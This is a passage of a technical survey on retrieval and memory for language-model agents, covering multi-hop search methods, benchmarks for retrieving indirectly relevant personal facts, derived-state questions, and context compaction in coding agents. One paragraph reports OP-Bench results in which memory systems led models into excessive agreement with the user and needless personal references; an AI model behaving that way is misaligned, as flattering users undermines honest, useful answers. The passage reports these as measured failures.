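Splitting the question in advance makes each search narrower. *ConRAG* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a plan with blanks. For the Aylwin question, the first step would be "Who directed Aylwin?" and the next "Where was ___ born?" When the first step returns "Henry Edwards", the software puts the name into the blank and searches with the completed question. Each later step receives only the answers and notes it depends on. Steps that don't depend on each other run at the same time, such as looking up the directors of two films to find out which director was older.

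On MuSiQue, filling the blanks raised accuracy by 1.9 points on two-hop questions, 12.7 on three-hop and 13.2 on four-hop, compared with the same system without this step. The software filled at least one blank in 18 per cent of two-hop questions and 88 per cent of four-hop ones, which probably explains much of the difference in gains. Zhu and colleagues warn that a filled blank may hold a wrong answer. If the first step wrongly returned "Frank Launder", the second would find the wrong birthplace with no sign of a problem.

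### Separate passes for recall and precision

A system can also search widely and then remove most of what it found, as a reranker does. Nahid and Rafiei's *PRISM* (2025) divides this work among three prompted models. An Analyzer splits the question into smaller ones. A Selector reads the candidate passages and keeps only those that clearly help. An Adder, given the Selector's choices, then reads the same candidates and looks for anything missing. In the Aylwin case, the Selector might keep only the film's passage, and the Adder would find that it doesn't answer the question about birth. The Selector and Adder repeat this up to three times.

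Nahid and Rafiei also measured how much distractors lower accuracy. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered 19.8 per cent of questions exactly right when it read all 20 candidate passages, 31.2 per cent when it read the passages PRISM chose, and 38.8 per cent when it read only the gold evidence. Twenty passages fill a tiny part of GPT-4o's context window, so the distractors caused the loss, not a lack of room.

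PRISM's recall on MuSiQue was 83.2 per cent, against 57.1 for IRCoT, but the comparison favours PRISM because it chose from the 10 or 20 candidates that each benchmark supplies per question, while IRCoT's figures come from searches over whole collections. In a real store, a first search has to produce the candidates, and the Adder, like a reranker, can't recover what that search missed. It would be sensible to search with k = 20 at each hop, then use PRISM's two passes to cut the 80 passages from four hops down to a handful.

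### Working out the links in advance

The link between Aylwin and Weston-super-Mare exists before anybody asks about it. Bao and Shi's IndexRAG looks for such links while it builds the index:

1. A model reads each document and extracts its facts and the people, places and things it mentions.
2. The software finds every entity that appears in two to ten documents. It skips commoner ones because they would link almost everything.
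3. For each of these entities, the model reads the related facts from up to five documents and writes bridging facts that combine them, such as "The director of the film Aylwin was born in Weston-super-Mare."
4. The software embeds the bridging facts and stores them with the ordinary ones.

A single search can then find the combined fact because it closely resembles the question. Bridging facts are short and tend to crowd out fuller passages, so IndexRAG allows at most three among the ten results.

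With one search and one model call per question, IndexRAG raised the average F1 on three benchmarks from 47.1 to 51.7. The gain comes from the model reading the bridging facts. When Bao and Shi left them in the index but removed them from the model's input, the scores fell to about the level of plain retrieval. Indexing the MuSiQue passages cost $3.67, and the bridging step accounted for 14 per cent of that.

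Bridging facts help less as chains get longer, because most of them join only two documents. On MuSiQue, they raised exact match by 6.2 points on two-hop questions, 3.1 on three-hop and 1.4 on four-hop. They can also be wrong. If two people called Henry Edwards appear in the store, the model may give one the other's birthplace, and the search will then return the error as an established fact. Bridging facts therefore need pointers to their sources, as summaries do.

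Bridging facts also make passage recall, the usual measure of search quality, misleading. When Bao and Shi added them on MuSiQue, the share of needed original passages in the top ten fell from 62.0 to 52.8 per cent, but exact matches rose from 18.1 to 22.4.

### Spreading relevance over a graph

HippoRAG (Gutiérrez et al., 2024) stores links between facts but combines the facts only when a question arrives. A model extracts facts from each passage as triples, such as (Henry Edwards, directed, Aylwin), and HippoRAG joins them into a graph of entities. For each question, it runs personalised PageRank on the graph to find passages a few links away from the entities in the question. GraphRAG also builds an entity graph, but uses it to write community summaries.

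PageRank was Google's original method of ranking web pages. Imagine somebody wandering along the links at random. At each step they follow a link with probability d, and otherwise they jump back to an entity that the question names. An entity's score is the share of time they spend there. In the notation Liu and colleagues use,

π = (1 − d) r + d Tᵀπ

Here π is the list of scores, r lists the entities to jump back to, and T holds the probability of moving from each entity to every other.

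In a small example graph, Edwards is linked to Aylwin, to Weston-super-Mare, and to In the Soup, another film he directed. A passage about Frank Launder is not linked to any of these. Aylwin appears in the question, so every jump goes there. Links run both ways and d = 0.5, as in the simplified version of HippoRAG that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used for comparison in *HKVM-RAG*.

| Step | Aylwin | Edwards | Weston-super-Mare | In the Soup |
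|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.375 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Final | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

At step 2, half of Edwards's score of 0.5 is split equally among his three neighbours, so each gets 0.083, and Aylwin gets another 0.5 from the jumps. We can calculate the final scores directly, without more steps. The other three entities link only to Edwards, so he receives half of their combined score. If his score is e, then e = 0.5 × (1 − e), so e = 1/3. Weston-super-Mare gets a third of half of that, or 1/18.

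A passage's score is the sum of the scores of the entities it mentions. The film's passage gets 0.889, the birthplace passage gets 0.389, and the passage about Launder gets 0. The search has found the second fact even though Edwards's name is not in the question.

The In the Soup passage also scores 0.389, because the walk follows all links equally and ignores that the question is about a birth. The problem is worse for longer chains. Suppose the question asks for the county where the director was born, and another passage links Weston-super-Mare to Somerset. With that link in the graph, the Somerset passage scores 0.076 and the irrelevant In the Soup passage 0.371. An entity with many links weakens the signal further. If Edwards had 50 links, each neighbour would get about 0.003.

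HippoRAG 2 (2025) tries to reduce these errors. It adds the passages themselves to the graph, matches the question against whole triples as well as passages, and has a model discard irrelevant triples before the walk begins. Liu and colleagues' HyperAddress goes further by adjusting the links for each question. A small model reads the ten best passages and the question without generating text. The software then gives more weight to names in the passages that the model's attention connects to phrases such as "the director of the film Aylwin". On MuSiQue, this raised the share of needed passages in the top five from 74.7 to 83.1 per cent, and on four-hop questions from 47.8 to 57.9 per cent.

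### Stepwise search against perfect evidence

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested the usual assumption that no search can beat giving a model exactly the passages it needs. They ran 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. The models answered with no evidence, with all the gold passages at once, or by searching in steps. In the stepwise condition, each search returned ten passages, and the model wrote a partial answer, then either searched again or stopped, with a limit of five searches. It saw the latest ten passages in full and only the best two from each earlier search.

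Astaraki and colleagues added a control for three of the models that gave each one all the gold passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Accuracy (%) | No evidence | Gold evidence | Gold evidence with reasoning | Stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
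| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | – | 87.7 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | – | 75.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 37.2 | 69.1 | – | 80.9 |

Stepwise search scored higher than answering from the gold evidence for every model, by 11.8 points on average. Much of this gap came from how little room the models had to reason when given the gold evidence. GPT-4o's answers averaged ten tokens with the gold evidence and 449 with stepwise search. In a control that gave it room to reason with the gold evidence, the gap shrank from 25.6 points to 3.9, and the gap for the other two models was about three points. A three-point gap on 1,186 questions is not far outside what chance can produce, though stepwise search was still ahead for all three models.

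Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to staging, in which the model works on one link at a time and writes down what it has established, without being distracted by passages for other links. The length of the gold evidence is an unlikely cause, since even a four-hop question had only about 750 tokens of it.

Alternatively, the search may have found useful text that the gold evidence lacked. Five searches return up to 50 passages of 220 words, and one of these passages may state the answer more plainly or give another name for a compound. Giving the model the gold passages one at a time would separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this. The study also used a single benchmark and models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better with the gold evidence.

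Stepwise search was 77.9 per cent accurate when the searches covered every hop and 49.2 per cent accurate when they missed at least one. For 87.3 per cent of wrong answers, the correct answer was in the retrieved text but the model did not use it. Mistral Large correctly answered many questions that it had got wrong with gold evidence, but it also got nearly as many wrong that it had answered correctly with gold evidence, so its net gain was only 2.7 points.

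The largest gap in accuracy is between runs with and without what Astaraki and colleagues call a distractor latch, in which the search fixes on a similar but wrong item. Accuracy was 84.8 per cent in runs without a latch and 30.9 per cent in runs with one. In one example, the model had to name the class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) that works alongside another class, which the question described but did not name. The answer was N-heterocyclic carbenes. The first search returned a sentence naming both classes, but the later searches continued to look for phosphines, the class described in the question, and the model answered "phosphine ligands".

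This doesn't mean that latching causes a 54-point drop. A prompted model labelled the runs after they had finished, by comparing the names in the retrieved text with those in the correct chain of facts. An agent that has already gone wrong searches for the wrong item and retrieves text about it, so its failure makes the label more likely. Hard questions, with many similar compounds, probably also cause both latching and wrong answers. Measuring the effect of latching would require adding misleading passages to randomly chosen runs and comparing the results. Latching is still a useful warning sign. If an agent's last three searches all concern an item that the question mentions only in passing, the harness could make it reread the question.

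### When a graph repays its cost

Liu and colleagues ran the main designs on the same passages with the same embedding model. The first three columns show the share of needed passages that appear in the top five results. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are two other multi-hop benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia.

| | MuSiQue (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) | GPU hours to index MuSiQue | Seconds per MuSiQue question |
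|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 69.9 | 76.8 | 94.8 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| LinearRAG | 73.8 | 92.2 | 96.0 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 75.3 | 93.2 | 95.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| IRCoT, 27B model | 78.9 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 0.07 | 11.8 |
| HyperAddress | 83.1 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 2.3 | 0.51 |

On HotpotQA, embedding search finds nearly all the evidence, so HippoRAG 2's graph adds only one point, and it takes sixty times the indexing work. The graph adds 16 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions follow relations between named people and works, which suits a graph of entities.

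HippoRAG 2 and IRCoT find about the same amount of evidence, so the choice between them depends on how many questions people will ask. HippoRAG 2's graph takes about four more GPU hours to build but saves nine seconds per question, so it saves GPU time overall after roughly 1,650 questions if each question occupies the GPU for the whole time. New documents add to the graph's build time. LinearRAG, by Zhuang and colleagues, links passages and sentences through the entities they mention, without using a model to extract relations. It comes within two points of HippoRAG 2 on all three benchmarks and takes under a third of the indexing time, so a builder who wants a graph could reasonably start with it.

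Gains attributed to the graph may also come from other parts of a system. Zhu and colleagues' ConRAG averaged 60.1 per cent on the three benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, against 37.5 for plain retrieval. When they removed the graph and searched only the text, it still scored about 57.7. Splitting the question and answering it in steps probably accounts for most of the gain. In the same comparison, HippoRAG 2 scored 45.9 and GraphRAG 35.7, slightly below plain retrieval.

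Extraction errors can undo a graph's advantage because a single missing or incorrect link can break a chain. If a model extracted nine links in ten correctly, and the errors were independent, only 66 per cent of four-link chains would survive. A chain can also break where one person appears under two names. A better extraction model may not remove the problem. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) found similar patterns of error whichever model built the graph, though error rates differed. It proposes checking after each hop whether the evidence is sufficient, and trying to recover what is missing.

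Choosing the right path can matter as much as extracting the links. When Zhang and colleagues gave their HKVM-RAG system the correct path for each MuSiQue question and kept the extracted facts the same, its F1 rose from 39.9 to 74.3. Their graph search was not good enough to replace ordinary search on HotpotQA. But combining its rankings with those of a multi-vector model beat the multi-vector model alone by 6 to 11 points on the three benchmarks.

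An agent that already has a search tool can follow chains without a graph, so a builder should first measure how well it does this on questions sorted by number of hops. A graph is worth trying if the agent keeps missing later hops or takes too long to find them, and if the documents are fairly stable and name people and things consistently. Even then, the ordinary text index should stay in use, so that the agent can still find a passage when the graph is missing a link to it.

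## When the needed record does not resemble the question

The searches described so far need some resemblance between a question and the records that answer it. Even a multi-hop search starts from a name or phrase in the question and moves from there to other records. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), Li, Du and colleagues call this assumption the retrieval hypothesis, which holds that if a memory is necessary for answering a query, a relevance score computed from the query alone can find it. The hypothesis would always hold if the scorer were a full language model that read every record alongside the question, but retrieval is meant to avoid that much reading. With the fast scores that real systems use, the hypothesis fails when only general knowledge connects the question to the record, and when no single record contains the answer.

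### A link that only world knowledge supplies

A user tells an assistant, "I have a tree nut allergy", and many sessions later asks for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so the assistant should warn the user, but neither message mentions almonds. Li and colleagues tried this on xMemory, a system that keeps separate stores for episodes and for general facts. When asked about the allergy directly, it correctly recalled that the user had got hives from trail mix, but when asked for macarons, it gave a recipe with 110 grams of almond flour and no warning. It did suggest a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", presumably because a taste for mangoes resembles a question about dessert more than an allergy does.

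InMind, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 125 tasks that depend on a personal fact the question does not obviously point to. In one, a user with a pending application for US residency plans a short trip to Canada, which could jeopardise the application. Models wrote 1,000 candidate tasks from public sources such as drug labels and safety regulations, each with a personal fact, a direct question about it, and an indirect question whose answer it should change. Li and colleagues then discarded 700 because keyword search or a small embedding model could easily match the fact to the indirect question. Further checks left 113, and experts added 12. Because InMind was designed to include only cases without an obvious retrieval cue, its scores show how systems handle such requests but not how often users make them.

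The researchers inserted each fact into the ninth of 47 chat sessions, ran the remaining 38, and then used three controls to locate the failure:

1. They asked the direct question, to see whether the system had stored the fact.
2. They gave the answering model, GPT-5-mini, the fact alongside the indirect question, to see whether it knew the connection.
3. They checked whether the fact had reached the model on the indirect question, without looking at the answer.

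The table shows the results with the larger of two embedding models. A-RAG is an agent that can search by keyword or meaning in up to 15 steps.

| Share of 125 tasks (%) | Recalled when asked directly | Reached the model on the indirect question | Applied in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the input | – | 100 | 84.0 |
| Plain embedding search | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
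| A-Mem | 100 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

The systems had stored most of the facts, and the model usually knew the connection, but the search rarely found the fact. Plain embedding search was marked as applying the fact in 16 per cent of tasks but found it in only 6.4 per cent, so the first figure must be too high. GPT-5-mini also marked the answers, and an expert who checked 100 of its verdicts found 15 mistakes, all of which were too generous. When the marking ignored where a warning came from, the retrieval systems gave the right one in 18 to 30 per cent of tasks, often as a general caution about allergies, compared with 86 per cent when the fact was in the input.

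Longer embeddings helped only slightly. Every system delivered more facts with the larger model, which has eight times as many dimensions as the smaller one, but none delivered more than 12 per cent. A single record is enough here, so this problem differs from the limit on how many sets of records a vector of a given length can pick out.

Searching repeatedly didn't help much either, because A-RAG had to guess what to look for. If a user asked about lilies for a table centrepiece, an agent would have to think of the fact that many lilies are poisonous to cats, and then search for "does the user keep a cat?" A harness could run some of these searches automatically, for example by looking up allergies and diet before answering any question about food. The high scores on direct questions suggest that this would work, but Li and colleagues did not test it, and it would cover only the categories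 that a builder had thought to list.

### Keeping some facts always in view

The alternative is to put important facts in the model's input before any question arrives, much as MemGPT does with a fixed block of its context window. Li and colleagues tried a simple version that used no search. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a single text file of at most 200 lines, and the harness placed the whole file in the input for every question. This profile scored 68.8 per cent on the indirect questions and 98.4 per cent on the direct ones.

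The file is at most 25,000 bytes, or about 6,000 tokens. At that size, reading it costs about five cents per call at Fable 5.2's full input price and about a tenth of a cent from the cache. The file changes only between sessions, so it can stay cached throughout each one.

Personal facts in the input can also distort answers to unrelated questions. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested for needless personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and repetitive answers. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 per cent. On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that builds a picture of the user. Some drop was inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring up personal facts. The tests also used retrieved memories rather than a fixed profile.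 *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that irrelevant memories also influenced the settings agents chose when calling tools. InMind rewards relevant warnings but doesn't penalise needless ones, so the profile's 68.8 per cent doesn't show whether it made the assistant overcautious.

It is still unclear how a system should choose which facts to keep in view. Li and colleagues gave instructions to store a fact only if it would change the assistant's advice, or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. That rule suits InMind, which leans towards health and safety, and may work less well elsewhere. The test history was also short enough that 200 lines may have been enough, whereas years of use would force the system to drop some facts.

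Frequency is a poor guide to which facts an agent should keep in context. MemoryOS keeps a profile there, but fills it from topics that come up often, so an allergy mentioned once would stay out unless later searches or conversations returned to it. A rule based on the consequences of forgetting a fact would do better here, but those consequences depend on the agent's job. For example, a coding agent can safely forget an allergy that a travel assistant needs to remember.

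### Preparing the link when the fact is stored

Some systems try to predict how a fact might be used when they store it. In *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes "triggers", which are descriptions of situations where a memory might matter. If a user mentions a colleague's seafood allergy, a trigger might describe choosing a restaurant for a team dinner. A later question about dinner then resembles the trigger, even though it doesn't resemble the allergy. T-Mem scored 74.8 per cent on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of indirect links within conversations, against 48.6 for the best earlier system. Removing the triggers attached to whole stretches of dialogue lowered its score to 52.6. Storing one conversation took about 970 model calls and 1.6 million tokens.

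T-Mem did much worse on another team's test than on LoCoMo-Plus. In *Towards Root Memory*, Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built IMLogic, which has 2,216 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In a typical case, a user who likes fish tanks asks about buying one, and the best answer takes into account that the user's cat could get at the fish in an open tank. T-Mem scored 44.2 per cent, the best of eight memory systems. An older model built its memory in this test, which may explain part of the gap. It is also hard for any model to foresee every situation in which a fact might matter.

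Ding and colleagues' own method, RootMem, writes rules such as "allow for the cat when the user asks about the studio", each with supporting facts. When a question arrives, a model reads the rules and picks those that apply, so relevance no longer depends on similarity. RootMem scored 55.2 per cent, compared with 43.4 for the best ordinary retrieval method. *Madeleine* (2026) instead trains the software that embeds questions to recognise such associations, so recall needs no model call.

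Putting all of a user's records in the model's input, about 750 per user, did better than any of these on IMLogic but still left many errors. GPT-5.1 answered 70.4 per cent of questions correctly and Qwen3-Max 75.5 per cent. Both wrongly chose the option that matched the user's apparent preference about a fifth of the time. Similarly, *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of role-playing characters, examined 100 failed replies and found that in 64 of them the model had received the needed memory but not used it.

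### An answer that no record contains

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDerive*, study facts that no record states but that follow from several records by rules. They call these derived states. Their running example uses invented places and asks how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country:

| Month | New record | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January | Vera is based in Ashfell. Ashfell and Corby are in Corvia, Lunmar is in Meleth, and Halewick is in Drossel. | Unknown |
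| February | A hotel in Lunmar for the trip called Anser | Unknown |
| March | A hotel in Halewick for the trip called Grus | Unknown |
| April | A hotel in Halewick for the trip called Ibex | Unknown |
| June | Vera's travel record lists these three trips and no others. | 3 |
| July | Grus moves from the Halewick hotel to one in Corby. | 2 |
| August | A colleague remarks in a chat that Vera is abroad more than at her desk. | 2 |

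The July record changes the answer, although it only concerns a hotel and doesn't mention countries or the number of trips. It matters because other records put Corby and Vera's office in the same country. The August remark sounds the most relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The answer is unknown until June because there might be other trips. In the benchmark's full version of this question, the answer depends on 44 records.

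A program calculates the correct answer from rules such as

outside(P, T) ← trip(P, T), country(T, N), home(P, M), N ≠ M

Trip T is outside person P's home country if P made the trip, the trip went to country N, P's home country is M, and N and M differ. The program also records every intermediate result, so Gao and colleagues can check each step as well as the final answer.

MemDerive has 1,503 questions about travel, shopping and degree planning, over ten histories that average about 470 records. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, answered every question from whatever each system supplied. The four memory systems scored 30 to 48 per cent, with Mem0 the best, and BM25 keyword search scored 58 per cent. The model scored 80 per cent with the full history and 96 per cent with only the supporting records. Memory systems answered 73 to 93 per cent of questions correctly when the answer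 depended on one record, but only 15 to 27 per cent when it depended on ten or more.

Part of BM25's lead came from giving the model more text, because each system returned 15 items per question and BM25's items were whole sessions. On a sample of 400 questions where every system could supply the same number of tokens, Mem0 reached 77.3 per cent with 8,000 tokens and BM25 reached 78.8 per cent with 16,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Turning on moderate reasoning raised the model's score on the full history from 80 to 93 per cent. Histories of this size fit in current context windows, so the ranking of the memory systems matters more for histories that are too long to fit.

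### Inputs that a system has but does not gather

Gao and colleagues then asked each system about the intermediate steps, such as which country Vera is based in. Depending on the memory system, 61 to 85 per cent of wrong answers lacked at least one input that the system supplied correctly when asked directly. The other columns below show how often each system supplied facts and rules on request, and the share of wrong answers that became right when the answering model rebuilt the answer from the system's replies to these smaller questions. LightMem compresses conversations before storing them.

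| Per cent | Facts supplied when asked directly | Rules supplied when asked directly | Wrong answers with an available input not gathered | Wrong answers repaired by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94 | 92 | 67 | 62 |
| Cognee | 93 | 84 | 70 | 52 |
| Mem0 | 90 | 17 | 78 | 33 |
| MemoryOS | 80 | 76 | 85 | 35 |
| LightMem | 56 | 8 | 61 | 9 |

Splitting a question into smaller questions about its inputs helps when the system has kept those inputs. This raised overall accuracy by up to 30 points, but an agent would probably gain less in practice, because the researchers took the smaller questions from the answer key and an agent has to work them out itself.

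Splitting also helps less when each smaller question needs many records. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, Gao and colleagues asked which games a user called Nate could play to relax, meaning those he had played but never in a tournament. They split this into one question about which games he had played and another about which he had played in tournaments. Even with the split, no memory system got more than 46.7 per cent of such questions right, while the same model got 86.7 per cent right when given the whole history. An agent can find Vera's home city with one search, but listing all of Nate's games may require reading every conversation.

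The rules column supports a simpler remedy. Mem0 supplied only 17 per cent of rules, such as a spending limit or an exception to a returns policy, probably because its extraction step targets facts about people and events. Gao and colleagues recommend storing each rule as its own record, with every version and its date, because 153 of their questions involve a rule that changed, but they did not build such a system. BM25 supplied 92 per cent of rules, which suggests that keeping the original text searchable would recover most of them, although the agent would still have to identify the version in force.

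### Changes that no message announces

Gao and colleagues tested upkeep by asking 132 questions at five points as the histories grew. They measured refresh, which is how often a system that had the old answer right also got the new one right after a change. The memory systems did so for 82.4 per cent of changes that a new record stated and 41.1 per cent of changes that it only implied, like Vera's hotel. BM25 and embedding search over the original text did so for 83.3 per cent of stated changes and 63.1 per cent of implied ones. Only 18 of the 106 changes were stated, so the figures for stated changes are rough.

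Gao and colleagues attribute the memory systems' low score on implied changes to stored results that were never recalculated. Failure to find the relevant records may also contribute. A system that never stored the number of Vera's trips will still answer "three" in July if its search misses the new booking.

World knowledge can also connect an everyday change to the fact it makes outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. Given the full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69 per cent of such knock-on changes when asked directly whether the old fact still held. It got only 14 per cent right when the question assumed the old fact was still true, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the user's daily ride.

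The prototype CUPMem checks for these effects when a new session arrives. A model identifies the areas of the user's life that the new information might affect, reviews the stored facts in those areas, and marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. It did worse on natural requests such as planning a week's commute, scoring 43 per cent on those involving knock-on changes, against 55 for Gemini.

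A system can also record which conclusions depend on which facts, as StateGraph does in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). For each suspected link, a model judges whether the conclusion would still hold without the fact. For example, StateGraph might store that a user is free on Friday afternoon and that a 3 p.m. review is therefore possible. If the user then mentions a Friday afternoon flight, the software follows the links and withdraws that conclusion, unless something else independently supports it.

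On 50 test cases, StateGraph scored an F1 of 79.5 at identifying which conclusions to withdraw, compared with 64.3 for the team's own version of CUPMem and 59.5 for the same model reading the full history. Without the check on each link, its F1 fell to 65.9, and the share of conclusions it withdrew wrongly rose from 5 to 19 per cent. Adding the same mechanism to Mem0 raised its F1 from 49.8 to 63.6.

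These results are promising but preliminary. Wang and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, used one model with its reasoning switched off, and did not record how many times they ran each test. StateGraph's first step found only 62.5 per cent of the true dependencies, and a missing dependency leaves an outdated conclusion in place. The same model proposes and checks the dependencies, so it may repeat its own mistakes.

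Keeping only the original records and working out each answer from them avoids outdated conclusions but costs more per question. In MemDerive, answering cost about five cents per question with BM25 and 0.6 to 2.5 cents with the memory systems, which spent at most $2.57 in total on building their stores. Storing a conclusion makes sense if people ask for it often and its inputs rarely change. Vera's home country is a good candidate, while the number of her foreign trips is a worse one because any booking could change it.

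## Shortening the history of a running agent

An agent's own history is also evidence, and on a long job it is often the first thing to outgrow the context window. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to move an online shop's payment code to a new library, but to leave the refund code alone and ask before changing the database. After two hundred steps, the history might contain these instructions, dozens of files, the output of every test and several failed fixes. The harness has to shorten this history without knowing which parts the agent will need later.

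### The procedure and its choices

A typical compaction goes like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the history after each step and acts when the count passes a threshold.
2. Some harnesses first replace old tool results with a short placeholder, which needs no model call.
3. If the history is still too long, a model reads it and writes a summary.
4. The harness builds a new history from its fixed instructions, the summary and, in some systems, the latest messages word for word.
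5. The agent continues from the new history. The full one usually stays on disk.

Most harnesses compact at 90 to 95 per cent of the window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). Waiting that long increases the risk of context rot and makes each call more expensive, but compacting earlier means more summaries, each of which may lose information. Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens per step and restarts from 20,000 after each compaction. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, it compacts every 28 steps, and reading its context from Fable 5.2's cache costs about 1.8 cents per call on average. With a threshold of 850,000, it compacts every 166 steps, and the average cost rises to about 8.7 cents. According to *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has recommended much lower thresholds, of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds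 of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

Clearing tool results is the gentlest option. Anthropic suggests dropping results that the agent can fetch again while keeping a record of the call. The coding agent would still see that it opened a file at step 40, and could open it again. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps the latest 40,000 or so tokens of tool results and clears older ones only if that frees at least 20,000. A minimum like this avoids invalidating the cache to free only a few tokens.

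Most agents base each new summary on the last one, because summarising the full history afresh each time would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 without caching and takes about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to repeat this for every question. MemGPT also folds old messages into a running summary.

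The summary request can reuse the prompt cache, as OpenCode's *Compaction* page explains. At Fable 5.2's prices, this cuts the cost of reading an 850,000-token history from $6.80 to 17 cents.

### What four coding agents do

Codex sets a threshold for each model, somewhat below its context window. When the history passes this threshold, the model summarises it using a fixed prompt, and the summary replaces the history. Codex then warns the user that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Gemini CLI works in much the same way, except that the user can set the threshold as a percentage of the window and the model writes its summary in structured XML.

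Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, and summarises only if those are not enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. It also keeps the project's main instruction file. But it loads some rules only when the agent opens a matching file, and these become part of the history, so they are summarised with everything else. If the user had attached the refund rule to the refund folder, it could be lost this way. The user can also start a compaction by hand and say what the summary should focus on.

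OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, starts compacting when the free space falls to 15 per cent of the model's limit, or to 16,000 tokens if that is more. The model summarises the whole conversation, and the harness keeps roughly the last 15,000 tokens alongside the summary, with long tool outputs shortened. The summary covers the objective and requirements, decisions, finished and current work, obstacles, next steps and relevant files. An experimental setting starts writing the summary at 85 per cent of the compaction threshold, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for it. Compaction can't help if fixed instructions and tool descriptions fill most of the window, because they are not part of the history.

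OpenAI also offers compaction as a service. Its *Compaction* guide describes an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. A builder can't read this item to check whether it contains the refund rule. OpenCode can use the service with OpenAI's models, but the item works only with the model that produced it. If the user switches models, OpenCode returns to the original conversation.

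### The smallest summary that could work

All these harnesses fix the summary before the next question arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, turns this into a precise problem. The history X is a set of items, such as file names, error messages and instructions. A function called the condenser turns it into a message of at most B bits. Later a question q arrives, and a second function, the interpreter, has to answer from the message and the question alone:

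answer = Int(Cond(X), q)

In practice, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

Computer scientists have studied the same situation for decades as one-way communication. Alice knows X and Bob knows the question q. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must answer the question without replying to her. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the smallest number of bits that keeps Bob's error at or below a chosen level, ε. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary has exactly this length. A compaction method and a communication protocol both consist of one function that writes the message and another that reads it, so any method that solves one problem also solves the other, with the same length and the same error.

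The theorem covers questions drawn from a known distribution, where ε limits the average error, and the worst possible question picked by someone who hasn't seen the summary. It does not cover questions from someone who reads the summary and then asks about whatever is missing. It also covers only one compaction. A second compaction that works only from the first summary can't recover what the first one lost. Systems such as recursive language models avoid this loss by keeping the text outside the window and rereading it for each question instead of committing to a summary.

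Known results about communication therefore apply to summaries. A lower bound on message length holds for every model, however capable, because no reader can recover information that is not in the message. An upper bound is less useful because it shows that some short message would be enough, but not that a language model could write or decode it.

The theory also distinguishes selecting items from writing a new message. Trimming old messages and clearing tool results are forms of selection, while a model's summary is generation. Suppose an agent works through a fixed list of 1,024 files and must remember exactly which ones it has changed. Naming one file takes 10 bits. If the agent has changed them all, a selection method has to keep all 1,024 names, or 10,240 bits. A generation method can send one bit per file, in list order, or 1,024 bits. In general, for n items, selection can need log₂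 n times as much space as generation. The saving depends on the reader also having the list, to know which file each bit stands for.

For some questions, no encoding saves much space. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has recorded which outside packages a program uses, and a user who later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with known security flaws. Suppose the program uses 1,000 of about four million packages. Since the user's list could contain any package, the summary has to identify all 1,000, which takes at least 1,000 × log₂(4,000,000 / 1,000), or about 12,000 bits. A plain list of package numbers would take 22,000 bits. If the agent keeps an approximate record that gives a false match 1 per cent of the time, checking a list of 100 packages the program doesn't use produces at least one false alarm 63 per cent of the time.

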